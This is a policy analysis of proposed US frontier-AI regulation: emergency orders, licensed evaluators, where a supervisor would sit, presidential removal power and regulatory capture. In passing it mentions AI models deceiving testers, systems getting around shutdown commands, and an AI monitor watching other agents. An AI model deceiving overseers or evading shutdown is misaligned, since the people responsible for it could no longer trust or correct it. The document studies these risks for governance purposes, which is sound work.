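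Section 8 extends an order to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned and compressed ones, but the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know of the order and act together with them. It usually would not bind a stranger who fine-tuned a downloaded copy, and it might not bind a website that hosted the weights unless the site was working with Cobalt. The Secretary could not order these people directly, because the power applies to frontier developers. Congress could extend it to large hosting sites, which would at least slow the spread of a dangerous model.

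An emergency order against an open model is therefore most useful in the days before release, when the catastrophic risk may already be "impending." But the Act doesn't require advance notice of a release. A developer's public report isn't due until the day of deployment, so the Secretary might not learn about the model until it is available to download. A waiting period before release, even one as short as the 21 days in Warner's July bill, would give the Secretary a chance to use the emergency power in time.

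### Models in internal use

The Secretary could also order Cobalt to stop its own staff from running a model. Without the Act's default rule on distilled models, Cobalt could have the suspended model produce training data for a successor and use the successor instead.

The government would have more trouble finding out whether Cobalt had obeyed. Customers notice when a company shuts down a public chatbot, but only employees can tell when it stops using an internal model, and section 8 gives officials no right to inspect the servers. The order itself could partly solve this, since the Secretary may make a restriction depend on specified safeguards. For example, it could allow limited internal use only while an outside evaluator received the usage logs. Congress could also let officials inspect the developer's computers while an order was in force. The agency could get a warrant by showing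 a judge the order.

A complete shutdown could sometimes increase the danger. If Cobalt used the suspended model to monitor its other AI agents, turning it off would leave them unmonitored. The Secretary could let the model continue as a monitor while banning its other uses, or require Cobalt to pause the agents before shutting the model down. Officials would need to know before the emergency how the company uses its models, and they would be unlikely to learn this from a short quarterly summary.

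The Secretary's provisional order might also come too late to stop an attack. An AI agent can break into another company's network within hours, and a developer has 72 hours to report most incidents. The developer's own staff would have to stop the attack, but the order could prevent another by stopping the tests or agents that caused it.

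## Supervision through licensed private evaluators and industry bodies

The Secretary of Commerce could use the emergency power only after someone had noticed the danger. At the largest developers, the FRONTIER Act gives much of the work of detecting such dangers to independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are government-licensed private evaluators. Other plans from 2026 would give this work to a single body funded by the AI industry.

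### Regulatory markets

The idea of licensing private evaluators instead of developers draws heavily on the work of Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), they argue that governments lack the specialized knowledge to turn public demands into good technical rules, and that an industry that regulates itself isn't accountable to the public. They propose that governments set the goals and require companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators, which would compete to find the best methods.

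Self-driving cars would suit this approach. A government might allow at most one serious crash per 10 million miles. One private regulator might make its clients run simulations, and another might monitor its clients' cars remotely. After a year or two, officials could compare the crash rates and revoke the license of the regulator whose clients did worse.

Catastrophes are too rare for officials to compare evaluators by their clients' safety records. Suppose a careful evaluator keeps each client's risk of a catastrophe at 1 percent a year, and a careless one lets it reach 3 percent. If each has two clients for five years, the careful evaluator has a 90 percent chance of a clean record (0.99^10), and the careless one has a 74 percent chance (0.97^10). Officials would therefore have to judge evaluators by their methods, which takes the same technical knowledge that the market was supposed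 to supply.

The case for private evaluators is stronger on flexibility and staffing. Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law. An evaluator could change its tests within a week of learning about a new kind of attack and pay experts more than the government usually does. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill as the start of a competitive marketplace.

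### How an evaluator would get and lose its license

Under the bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an applicant for a license would send the Under Secretary for AI Security a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would recommend fixes and check that the developer had made them. The plan would also list any subcontractors and the staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise on these decisions.

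The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if the plan was misleading, if the evaluator seriously departed from it or lost its independence, or if technology made the evaluator's methods obsolete. An evaluator would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out not to meet the Act's safety benchmark, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

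That defense gives evaluators a reason to report every weakness they find. Their reports might become long and overcautious, and an official might miss the one serious problem among 200 small ones. But an evaluator that wants to keep its clients has a reason to report too little, so some pressure to report more is useful.

Revocation matters more because evaluators would face little risk from lawsuits. A licensed evaluator would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophe, unless its willful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. A company whose factory burned down in the catastrophe could not sue even a dishonest evaluator. Some protection is reasonable, because damages from one catastrophe could bankrupt any evaluator, and few organizations would apply for a license on those terms. Congress could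 instead cap an evaluator's liability at several times its annual fees, so that it would still risk losing money.

The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, but the Act sets no deadline for licensing the first evaluator. Very large developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take a client. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the Act for doing little to set up the office that would issue the licenses. The Act creates the Under Secretary's post in a definition and authorizes no money for licensing evaluators.

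The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm, would report to Congress each year on the market for licensed evaluators. The report would cover how many evaluators there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and how independent they were of the industry. The office could warn Congress that the market had failed, but it would not have to check whether any evaluator's conclusions were right.

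### Reports, replies and referrals

Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, would have to give its evaluator timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose security rules only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its trade secrets and confidential business information. The evaluator would have a legal right to this access, whereas the assessors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there by agreement.

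The evaluator would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least once every six months. Its lead assessor would sign each report and certify that it left out nothing material. Cobalt and the Under Secretary would receive the report at the same time, so Cobalt could not hold back a bad one. Cobalt would then have 14 days to tell the evaluator what it had done, or planned to do, about each recommendation. The evaluator would have another seven days to judge whether Cobalt's response was enough. By the thirtieth day, Cobalt would have to send the Under Secretary a summary that included this judgment and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

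If an evaluator realized that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, perhaps because users had found a way around a filter, it would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If it determined that the model fell short of the benchmark in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then consider an emergency order.

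But the 72 hours begin when the evaluator makes its determination, and a cautious evaluator could spend weeks confirming its suspicions first. An earlier, provisional warning to the Under Secretary would help, though it would have to be confidential because some suspicions will turn out to be wrong.

More seriously, the Act doesn't clearly require Cobalt to follow the evaluator's advice. Cobalt could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to reply, but the penalty clause doesn't mention failing to fix the problem. If the evaluator found that a filter missed too many dangerous requests, Cobalt could reply that it would replace the filter next year. Even after the Under Secretary read the evaluator's opinion that this was inadequate, Cobalt could keep selling the model. The licensing rules must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action," which the Under Secretary might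 try to apply to developers, but the phrase comes from a list of rules about evaluators. The corrective orders in Representative Trahan's November revisions would be a more reliable solution.

### What changed after the June draft

The evaluators first appeared in the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft of June 2026. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* explains that the draft greatly expanded an idea from Illinois, whose legislature had just passed a bill requiring independent audits of frontier developers. The federal draft would have required audits twice a year. The sponsors changed the proposal considerably before introducing the FRONTIER Act, which according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* was seven weeks after the draft. The June column below relies mainly on Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

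| Subject | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who licenses evaluators | The director of CAISI | The Under Secretary for AI Security |
| Who must hire one | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Very large developers only |
| Who checks that a developer follows its own framework | The licensed evaluator | Mainly a separate auditor, who needs no license |
| Money for the agency | $100 million a year for 2027–2029, plus fees from evaluators and large developers | Fees to cover the cost of registering developers |
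| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No protection |
| State laws | Preempts laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Preempts laws on three subjects, with no end date |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes the June draft, under which the same organization would have checked both whether a developer obeyed the law and whether its precautions were adequate. The July bill mostly separates the two jobs. This considerably loosens the requirements for Birch, the invented retailer with an AI division. Birch's revenue would have required it to hire a licensed evaluator under the June draft, but under the July bill it would need only the compliance auditor.

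ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomes the new bill overall but objects that it preempts state safeguards and provides no route for whistleblowers. The lack of whistleblower protection would also make the evaluators' work harder, since they depend on employees who are willing to talk. The June draft had offered reinstatement and double back pay to workers punished for lawfully reporting a violation.

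### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The evaluator has to decide whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation." The Act defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

In a simple case, Cobalt's model would bring the public $30 billion in benefits, and the worst realistic accident would cost $1 trillion. The benefits exceed the expected loss as long as the chance of that accident is below 3 percent, because 3 percent of $1 trillion is $30 billion. But the evaluator's experts might put the chance anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent, which would put the expected loss anywhere from $1 billion to $100 billion. The model could then pass or fail depending on which expert the evaluator believed.

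The losses are hard to value too. If the accident also killed a million people, and the evaluator valued each life at $10 million, the total loss would rise to $11 trillion and the highest acceptable chance would fall to about 0.3 percent. The benefits are just as debatable. If a rival's model already does nine-tenths of the work, Cobalt's might add only $3 billion. The Act doesn't specify whether to count the whole benefit or only the added part, or how to compare deaths with dollars. Two honest evaluators could disagree on both questions, and Cobalt would prefer to hire the one whose method favored it.

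Even with perfect information, the benchmark would sometimes give the wrong answer because it compares total benefits with total risk. If the chance of the trillion-dollar accident were 2 percent, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass. A $50 million filter that cut that chance to 0.2 percent would save an expected $18 billion, yet the definition would not require Cobalt to install it. Congress could also require developers to take any precaution that costs much less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is close to the test courts often use in negligence cases.

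The benchmark also lets benefits to some people justify risks to others. Cobalt's customers and shareholders would receive most of the $30 billion, while people who had never used the model could die in the accident. A fixed ceiling on risk, like the FAA's limit for commercial space launches, would protect bystanders better. But it might block a model that could save many lives by speeding up medical research, which is presumably why the drafters included benefits. Adding a ceiling to the weighing test would be safer than using the test alone, though evaluators would still have to estimate probabilities that nobody knows how to measure.

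### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Under the July bill, a very large developer hires its own evaluator. With six such developers and three licensed evaluators, each evaluator would average two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. A developer could replace an evaluator after a harsh report without explaining why. The Under Secretary would already have the report and could order a second assessment, so an obvious dismissal might backfire. The greater danger is that an evaluator would soften its conclusions before writing the report.

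The Act is stricter about compliance auditors than about licensed evaluators, which is odd because the auditors are less important. It bans financial ties and results-based pay for auditors, but Section 5 doesn't repeat either ban for evaluators. The Under Secretary must write rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest and funding. These rules could include both bans, but a later administration could weaken them.

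Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, because listed companies choose and pay their auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, lost credibility, Congress kept this arrangement but added safeguards. It created a public board to inspect accounting firms, barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of an audit to change every five years.

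Trahan's November revisions would go further by letting the government assign evaluators to developers. In a November 19 announcement carried by Targeted News Service, she released a summary and promised the full text later.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for the general idea. Factories there used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. In the experiment, published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than auditors chosen and paid by the factories to report falsely that a reading met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

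The experiment changed several things at once, so assignment alone might achieve less. It also depended on repeat measurements, which are easier for smoke than for catastrophic risk. A second AI evaluator could rerun a test of whether a model helps novices make a toxin, but it could not measure the true probability of a disaster. Still, the Gujarat results suggest that Congress should change who pays evaluators as well as who chooses them. Developers could pay fees into a government fund, which would pay the evaluators at fixed rates.

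If officials assign evaluators to developers, they could send a hostile evaluator to a company that had criticized the president. Choosing at random among qualified evaluators, and letting the developer object to a specific conflict of interest, would largely prevent this. Random selection would offer little protection if there were only three evaluators. Assignments of perhaps three years would give evaluators time to learn a company's systems without becoming dependent on the company.

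### The companies' own plans

In June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation. OpenAI's blueprint, which covers the most capable AI systems, appeared on June 2, the same week that Altman met congressional leaders and Obernolte and Trahan released their draft. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, reviews each provision of the blueprint. Khan raises a concern about how to define a reportable incident, which also applies to private auditors because they would have to check whether a company had reported every incident.

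Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) explains that by July the heads of the three companies favored different institutions. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the FAA, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms.

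### Bodies modeled on FINRA

FINRA is a private nonprofit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses securities professionals and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). A firm generally has to join FINRA before it can sell securities to the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA, approves most of its rules and can overturn its penalties.

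Unlike the FRONTIER Act's evaluators, an AI body of this kind would have no competitors, so Cobalt could not look for a more lenient one. It could also discipline Cobalt as well as advise it, but the industry would still be paying for its own supervision.

Hassabis published his plan on July 14. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and review could become mandatory later. Most board members would be independent. Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs, and he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year. The voluntary stage would let the testers gain experience without waiting for Congress, but it would provide the least protection against developers that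 expected to fail the review, because they could choose not to take part.

Google's June plan already used the FINRA structure under the name "FARO," according to a Lawfare article whose author had proposed a similar body in April. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator modeled on FINRA. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy) dates the Bloomberg report to three days after Hassabis published his essay. The new body would report to the SEC under the Treasury plan (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*).

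The SEC has supervised a self-regulator for decades and already has legal tools to do so. However, its staff's expertise is in markets. If the AI body delayed a model because the model could help someone alter a virus, the SEC would need scientists from other agencies to judge whether the decision was sound.

FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can easily dominate it. An AI body might have between five and ten. If it had six members sharing the costs equally, each would fund a sixth of the budget. Much of the body's technical staff would probably come from its members too. The members would have a common interest in lenient rules. They would also be rivals, and one might press for a test that it could pass and a competitor could not. An independent majority on the board would limit both problems if those members had their own expert staff. Congress could also set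 the fees by law, so that no company could threaten to withhold them.

The courts may limit how much power an industry body could have over AI developers. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, until the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges were concerned about a private organization using government power without enough government control. If other courts follow that reasoning, an AI standards body could test models and recommend blocking them, but a public agency would have to review any order before it shut a company out of the market. A FINRA for AI would then need a capable government agency to review its orders, especially if a model had to come off the market within hours.

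### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, relies on voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

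The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards. That is a small problem, since they could spend January learning how each company works. A more serious problem is that the companies will hire the auditors, who will have the same conflict of interest as evaluators under the July version of the FRONTIER Act. A company that missed a deadline would break a promise to the president, while under the Act a very large developer that failed to hire an evaluator could owe $1 million a day.

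The accord's main advantage is that it can start now. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, the first required evaluation would probably come at least a year later. By then, auditors working under the accord would have learned which records to ask for and which controls fail in practice. Some might apply for licenses, although a year of fees from AI companies would make it harder to show that they were independent of the industry.

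## Where the agency would sit, who would control it, and the risk of capture

Licensed evaluators and auditors can find problems, but a government office would have to act on them. The office's place in the government would affect who could overrule its staff, how much it could pay them, and what else its parent department wanted from the same companies.

### Possible homes for a supervisor

Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King listed most of the options in April 2024, in the framework that led to S. 5616. They proposed that developers notify the government before starting to train a frontier model and get a license before releasing it. Officials would consider only biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers.

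The senators did not choose who would issue the licenses. They offered four possibilities:

- a committee of several agencies, like the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies
- the Commerce Department, which already writes technical standards and controls exports
- the Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories and is used to handling secrets
- a new agency

S. 5616, a U.S. Senate bill, put its review office in the Department of Commerce but kept part of the committee idea. Eight named bodies, including the National Security Agency and the Department of Health and Human Services, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more.

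| Home | Proposal | Who would lead it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce Department | S. 5616 | An Under Secretary whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
| Commerce Department | FRONTIER Act, July text | An Under Secretary whom the Secretary of Commerce appoints |
| Commerce Department | Representative Trahan's November revisions | A Senate-confirmed head of an Office of AI Security |
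| Energy Department | Hawley–Blumenthal bill, S. 2938 | The Energy Secretary |
| Independent body | Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Not specified |
| Independent commission | ControlAI's brief | Senate-confirmed commissioners from both parties |
| New cabinet department | Sanders–Casar bill | Presumably a cabinet secretary |

A department's other work can interfere with supervision. Commerce exists largely to help American companies grow and export, and a secretary who has promised to win the AI race may not want to hold back a leading model. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. The Energy Department has more of the necessary scientists than Commerce does, but its laboratories also work with AI developers as customers and research partners.

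A new agency could concentrate on supervision, but it would start without staff, offices or procedures. ControlAI prefers an agency outside Commerce, but accepts in its brief that Congress might reasonably choose Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security or a committee. It rules out only the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard for them to work with American companies. That objection would also apply to Senator Warner's July bill, which would send model weights to the National Security Agency.

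### The Sanders–Casar department, ban and pause

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, independent of Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat of Texas, proposed the most ambitious new body, a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a system of approvals.

Sanders and Casar's plan would ban superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could be easily modified to do so. The definition also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence and the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as getting around a shutdown command, from other systems.

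The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics," according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions.

The pause would stop development of the most advanced systems until the department was running and had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit its plans before developing such a system and get final approval before releasing it. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in S. 5616. A company could also face a "corporate death penalty," which presumably means the government would dissolve it.

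The definitions are the bill's main weakness. Leading models already match people on many written tasks, and some have deceived their testers. Taken literally, the definition in the summary could cover products that millions of people use, although Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems. News accounts of the finished bill describe superintelligence as exceeding human ability, a narrower standard than matching it, but the ban on deception could still cover existing models. The department would have to decide which systems Congress meant to cover, and whoever controlled it would have great power over the industry.

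The summary doesn't set an end date for the pause. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, opened a year later and had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. At that pace, the pause would last for years. But a president who opposed the pause could end it quickly by having the department issue weak rules. Developers would have a strong reason to ask for weak rules, since every month of the pause would cost them money.

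Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Casar said others had objected to a pause in the United States without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the domestic pause would not wait for it. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats will control the next one, but President Trump would still probably veto the bill, since he opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

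### Who appoints the head

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the Under Secretary for AI Security without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the president appoints, and the Senate confirms, every other Under Secretary of Commerce. It attributes the difference to a change of title. The June draft gave most of the same duties to the director of CAISI, whom the Secretary would also have appointed.

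Under the House bill, the Secretary could appoint the Under Secretary the day after the bill became law, which would help because the Under Secretary would have only 180 days to write three sets of rules. But the bill doesn't require the appointee to have any particular experience, and nobody outside the department would have to approve the choice. S. 5616 requires national security experience and Senate confirmation. The nominee would have to answer senators' questions in public, perhaps about stock in AI companies or how strictly to interpret the law. Trahan's November revisions would add Senate confirmation to the House bill.

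There is also a constitutional reason for Senate confirmation. A department head may appoint only "inferior" officers, whose work a superior directs. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that patent judges appointed by the Secretary of Commerce could not make final decisions that no superior could review. An evaluator that lost its license might make a similar argument against the Under Secretary. A court could probably solve the problem by letting the Secretary review the decision, but confirmation would avoid the lawsuit.

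Requiring Senate confirmation could let opponents disable the supervisor by delaying a vote on its head. The consumer bureau had no director until January 2012, partly because Republican senators refused to confirm anyone unless Congress weakened the bureau. It could not use some of its powers until the president appointed a director without Senate confirmation. Congress could prevent this by letting an acting head write the supervisor's first rules.

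### What *Trump v. Slaughter* leaves of independence

For most of a century, Congress made agencies independent by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that limit, reasoning that the commission's work resembled a legislature's or a court's.

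In 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without giving one of those reasons. She sued, and lower courts ordered her reinstatement. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire anyone who leads an agency that uses such power. The FTC uses this power when it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies or sues them in federal court.

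Every AI supervisor described so far would do at least one of those things. The president could therefore probably fire the commissioners in ControlAI's plan at any time, despite their staggered terms, and could probably also fire the leaders of Blumenthal and Hawley's independent body.

Two parts of the law are less settled:

- **The Federal Reserve.** In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court kept the protections for the Federal Reserve's governors because of its "distinct historical tradition." A new AI agency would have no such tradition.
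- **Inferior officers.** The Court did not decide whether the president may directly fire officials whom a department head appoints. It has allowed Congress to protect some of them in the past, but an Under Secretary who writes binding rules would be a poor candidate for protection.

Congress might also be able to protect the members of a body without power over companies from being fired by the president. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Congress could try having a protected body test models and publish the results, while an official whom the president can fire issues any orders to developers. The Court hasn't defined the limits of executive power, so this arrangement might fail if the testers could also demand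 model weights from developers.

Congress can still make an agency harder for one person to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose a five-member commission could have at most three members from one party and needed four to act. If the president fired the two members from outside that party, the remaining three could do nothing until the Senate confirmed a replacement. This would keep a president from using loyal commissioners to punish a developer. But a president who disliked supervision could easily stop it by firing members, so a quorum protects companies from a biased supervisor better than it protects the public from an inactive one. The quorum rule would also need an exception for emergencies.

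The president cannot fire judges, so requiring their approval for long restrictions would now provide more independence than staggered terms. But judicial approval would not help if the agency never brought a case.

### CAISI's size, and the price of expertise

The government's existing testing center, CAISI, shows that an agency's formal place in the government can matter little. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, calls CAISI an independent division of the Commerce Department, but two former officials told the reporter that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the center's findings, while others think the arrangement could bring it more money and attention.

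CAISI, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. In April 2026, CAISI's new director was fired within days of starting. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Collins 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*). The head of CAISI's parent institute has run the center since then, and the center has stopped publishing its research.

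A supervisor would need 25 people to keep as many at each of ten developers as METR used for its Anthropic study. If each cost $400,000 a year, including equipment and support, they would use up CAISI's entire budget, leaving nothing for writing rules or licensing evaluators.

Salaries are a further problem. The main federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, and leading developers pay experienced researchers several times that. S. 5616 would let the Under Secretary fill up to 50 posts outside the civil-service rules on hiring, pay and firing. The wording should be clarified, because one clause exempts these posts from all of title 5, the civil-service law, while the clause on pay mentions only parts of it. A lawyer could argue that a general pay ceiling elsewhere in title 5 still applies.

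Employees on loan from other agencies would help with questions about weapons. A nuclear scientist from the Energy Department might already have a security clearance and years of experience. But some of these employees would return to their agencies after a year, around the time they had learned how a developer works. The office would need permanent staff to keep that knowledge.

S. 5616 authorizes $50 million in total, without specifying how many years the money should last, and Congress would still have to appropriate it in a separate law. The FRONTIER Act dropped the special hiring power and the funding that were in the June draft. A separate bill from Representative Obernolte would write CAISI into law and authorize its funding. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved the bill in June.

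Fees on developers would give the supervisor money that does not depend on yearly budget fights. ControlAI recommends them and cites the FDA, which gets nearly half its budget from the industries it regulates. Every five years, the FDA and the drug industry negotiate the terms of the industry's fees, including how quickly the agency must review applications. The fees have paid for more reviewers, but they also give companies a regular chance to bargain with their regulator.

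The Office of Thrift Supervision is a worse precedent. It was funded by fees from the savings banks it oversaw, and Washington Mutual provided between 12 and 15 percent of its revenue. The office was lenient with the bank, which failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the office. If six AI developers split a supervisor's costs equally, each would provide a slightly larger share than Washington Mutual did. Each would still have less leverage, because a savings bank could switch to another regulator and take its fees with it, an option an AI developer would not have. Congress could reduce the leverage further by sending the fees to the Treasury, but the supervisor would then depend on yearly appropriations.

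### How companies could capture the supervisor

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator drifts toward serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. It doesn't require bribery, and officials may not notice it happening.

Capture is easier when there are few firms. Suppose a safety rule would cost six developers $200 million each a year and benefit Americans by an average of $10 each. The public would gain more than $3 billion, and the developers would lose $1.2 billion. But each developer could afford to spend millions fighting the rule, while no individual would hire a lobbyist to protect a $10 benefit. Officials would hear from six well-prepared companies every week and would almost never hear from the ordinary people who benefit.

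The supervisor would also depend on the companies' expertise. If Cobalt, the invented chatbot company, told officials that a test was impossible or would take a year, the agency might have nobody who could contradict it. Over time, officials might come to see the problem as Cobalt's engineers do. Even honest advice can have this effect, since engineers who have spent years on one approach to safety tend to think it is the best.

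The revolving door between government and industry could also lead to capture, since an official who hopes to work for a developer may avoid offending it. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in a 2018 study that US patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers by Ed deHaan and colleagues mostly found the opposite. Lawyers who later left for the private sector had pursued cases more aggressively, perhaps to show off their skill. AI examiners could behave either way, because a developer might hire someone for finding serious flaws or for being easy to work with. Their incentives depend heavily on whether outsiders can see the quality of their work.

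Companies can also influence which problems the government works on. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande asked 17 AI policy experts what would count as capture in the United States, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The table lists the channels of influence that came up most often, with an example of how each might affect a supervisor.

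| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Possible effect on a supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Staff study the risks that companies prefer to discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists persuade officials to narrow a rule |
| Academic capture | 10 | The professors who advise the agency depend on company grants |
| Information management | 9 | A company shows officials only its better test results |
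| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to a famous founder |
| Media capture | 7 | Reporters who want interviews go easy on a company |

The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. Capture can block regulation in Congress, before a supervisor exists.

The counts show how many experts raised each channel, not how much influence it has. Lobbying is easier to see than a company's decision to withhold a test result, so the experts may have underestimated withholding. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field. The study is more useful as a list of what to guard against than as a ranking. The revolving door, which most ethics rules address, is not among the six channels the experts raised most often.

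Since *Slaughter*, a company that can persuade the president may not need to influence the agency's staff, because the president can replace an agency head who won't cooperate.

### Which remedies would work

The conflict-of-interest rules in the 2023 framework from Senator Blumenthal's office were meant to limit capture and the revolving door. It is already a crime for federal employees to work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. This rule would be awkward for an AI supervisor, because the most knowledgeable recruits may own shares in a private company that they cannot easily sell. A former Cobalt engineer could not work on matters involving Cobalt, the company she understands best, until she had sold her shares. Congress could let such recruits work on other developers in the meantime. Advisers should face similar rules,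 since the study's experts were more concerned about academics than about job offers.

Cooling-off periods restrict what officials can do after they leave. General federal law bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but they can usually advise a company behind the scenes. The rule for bank examiners is stricter. Someone who served as a senior examiner of a bank for at least two months in their last year on the job cannot work for that bank for a year. Neither S. 5616 nor the July text of the FRONTIER Act includes a special rule like this for the supervisor's staff.

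A long, broad ban on working for AI companies after leaving the agency would keep good people from joining. Suppose an expert could earn $800,000 a year at a developer and $200,000 in government. Three years of public service would cost her $1.8 million in lost pay. If no AI company could hire her for a year afterward, the total might reach $2.6 million. The bank examiners' rule would bar her only from the developers she had recently examined, so she could work for a rival the day after she left.

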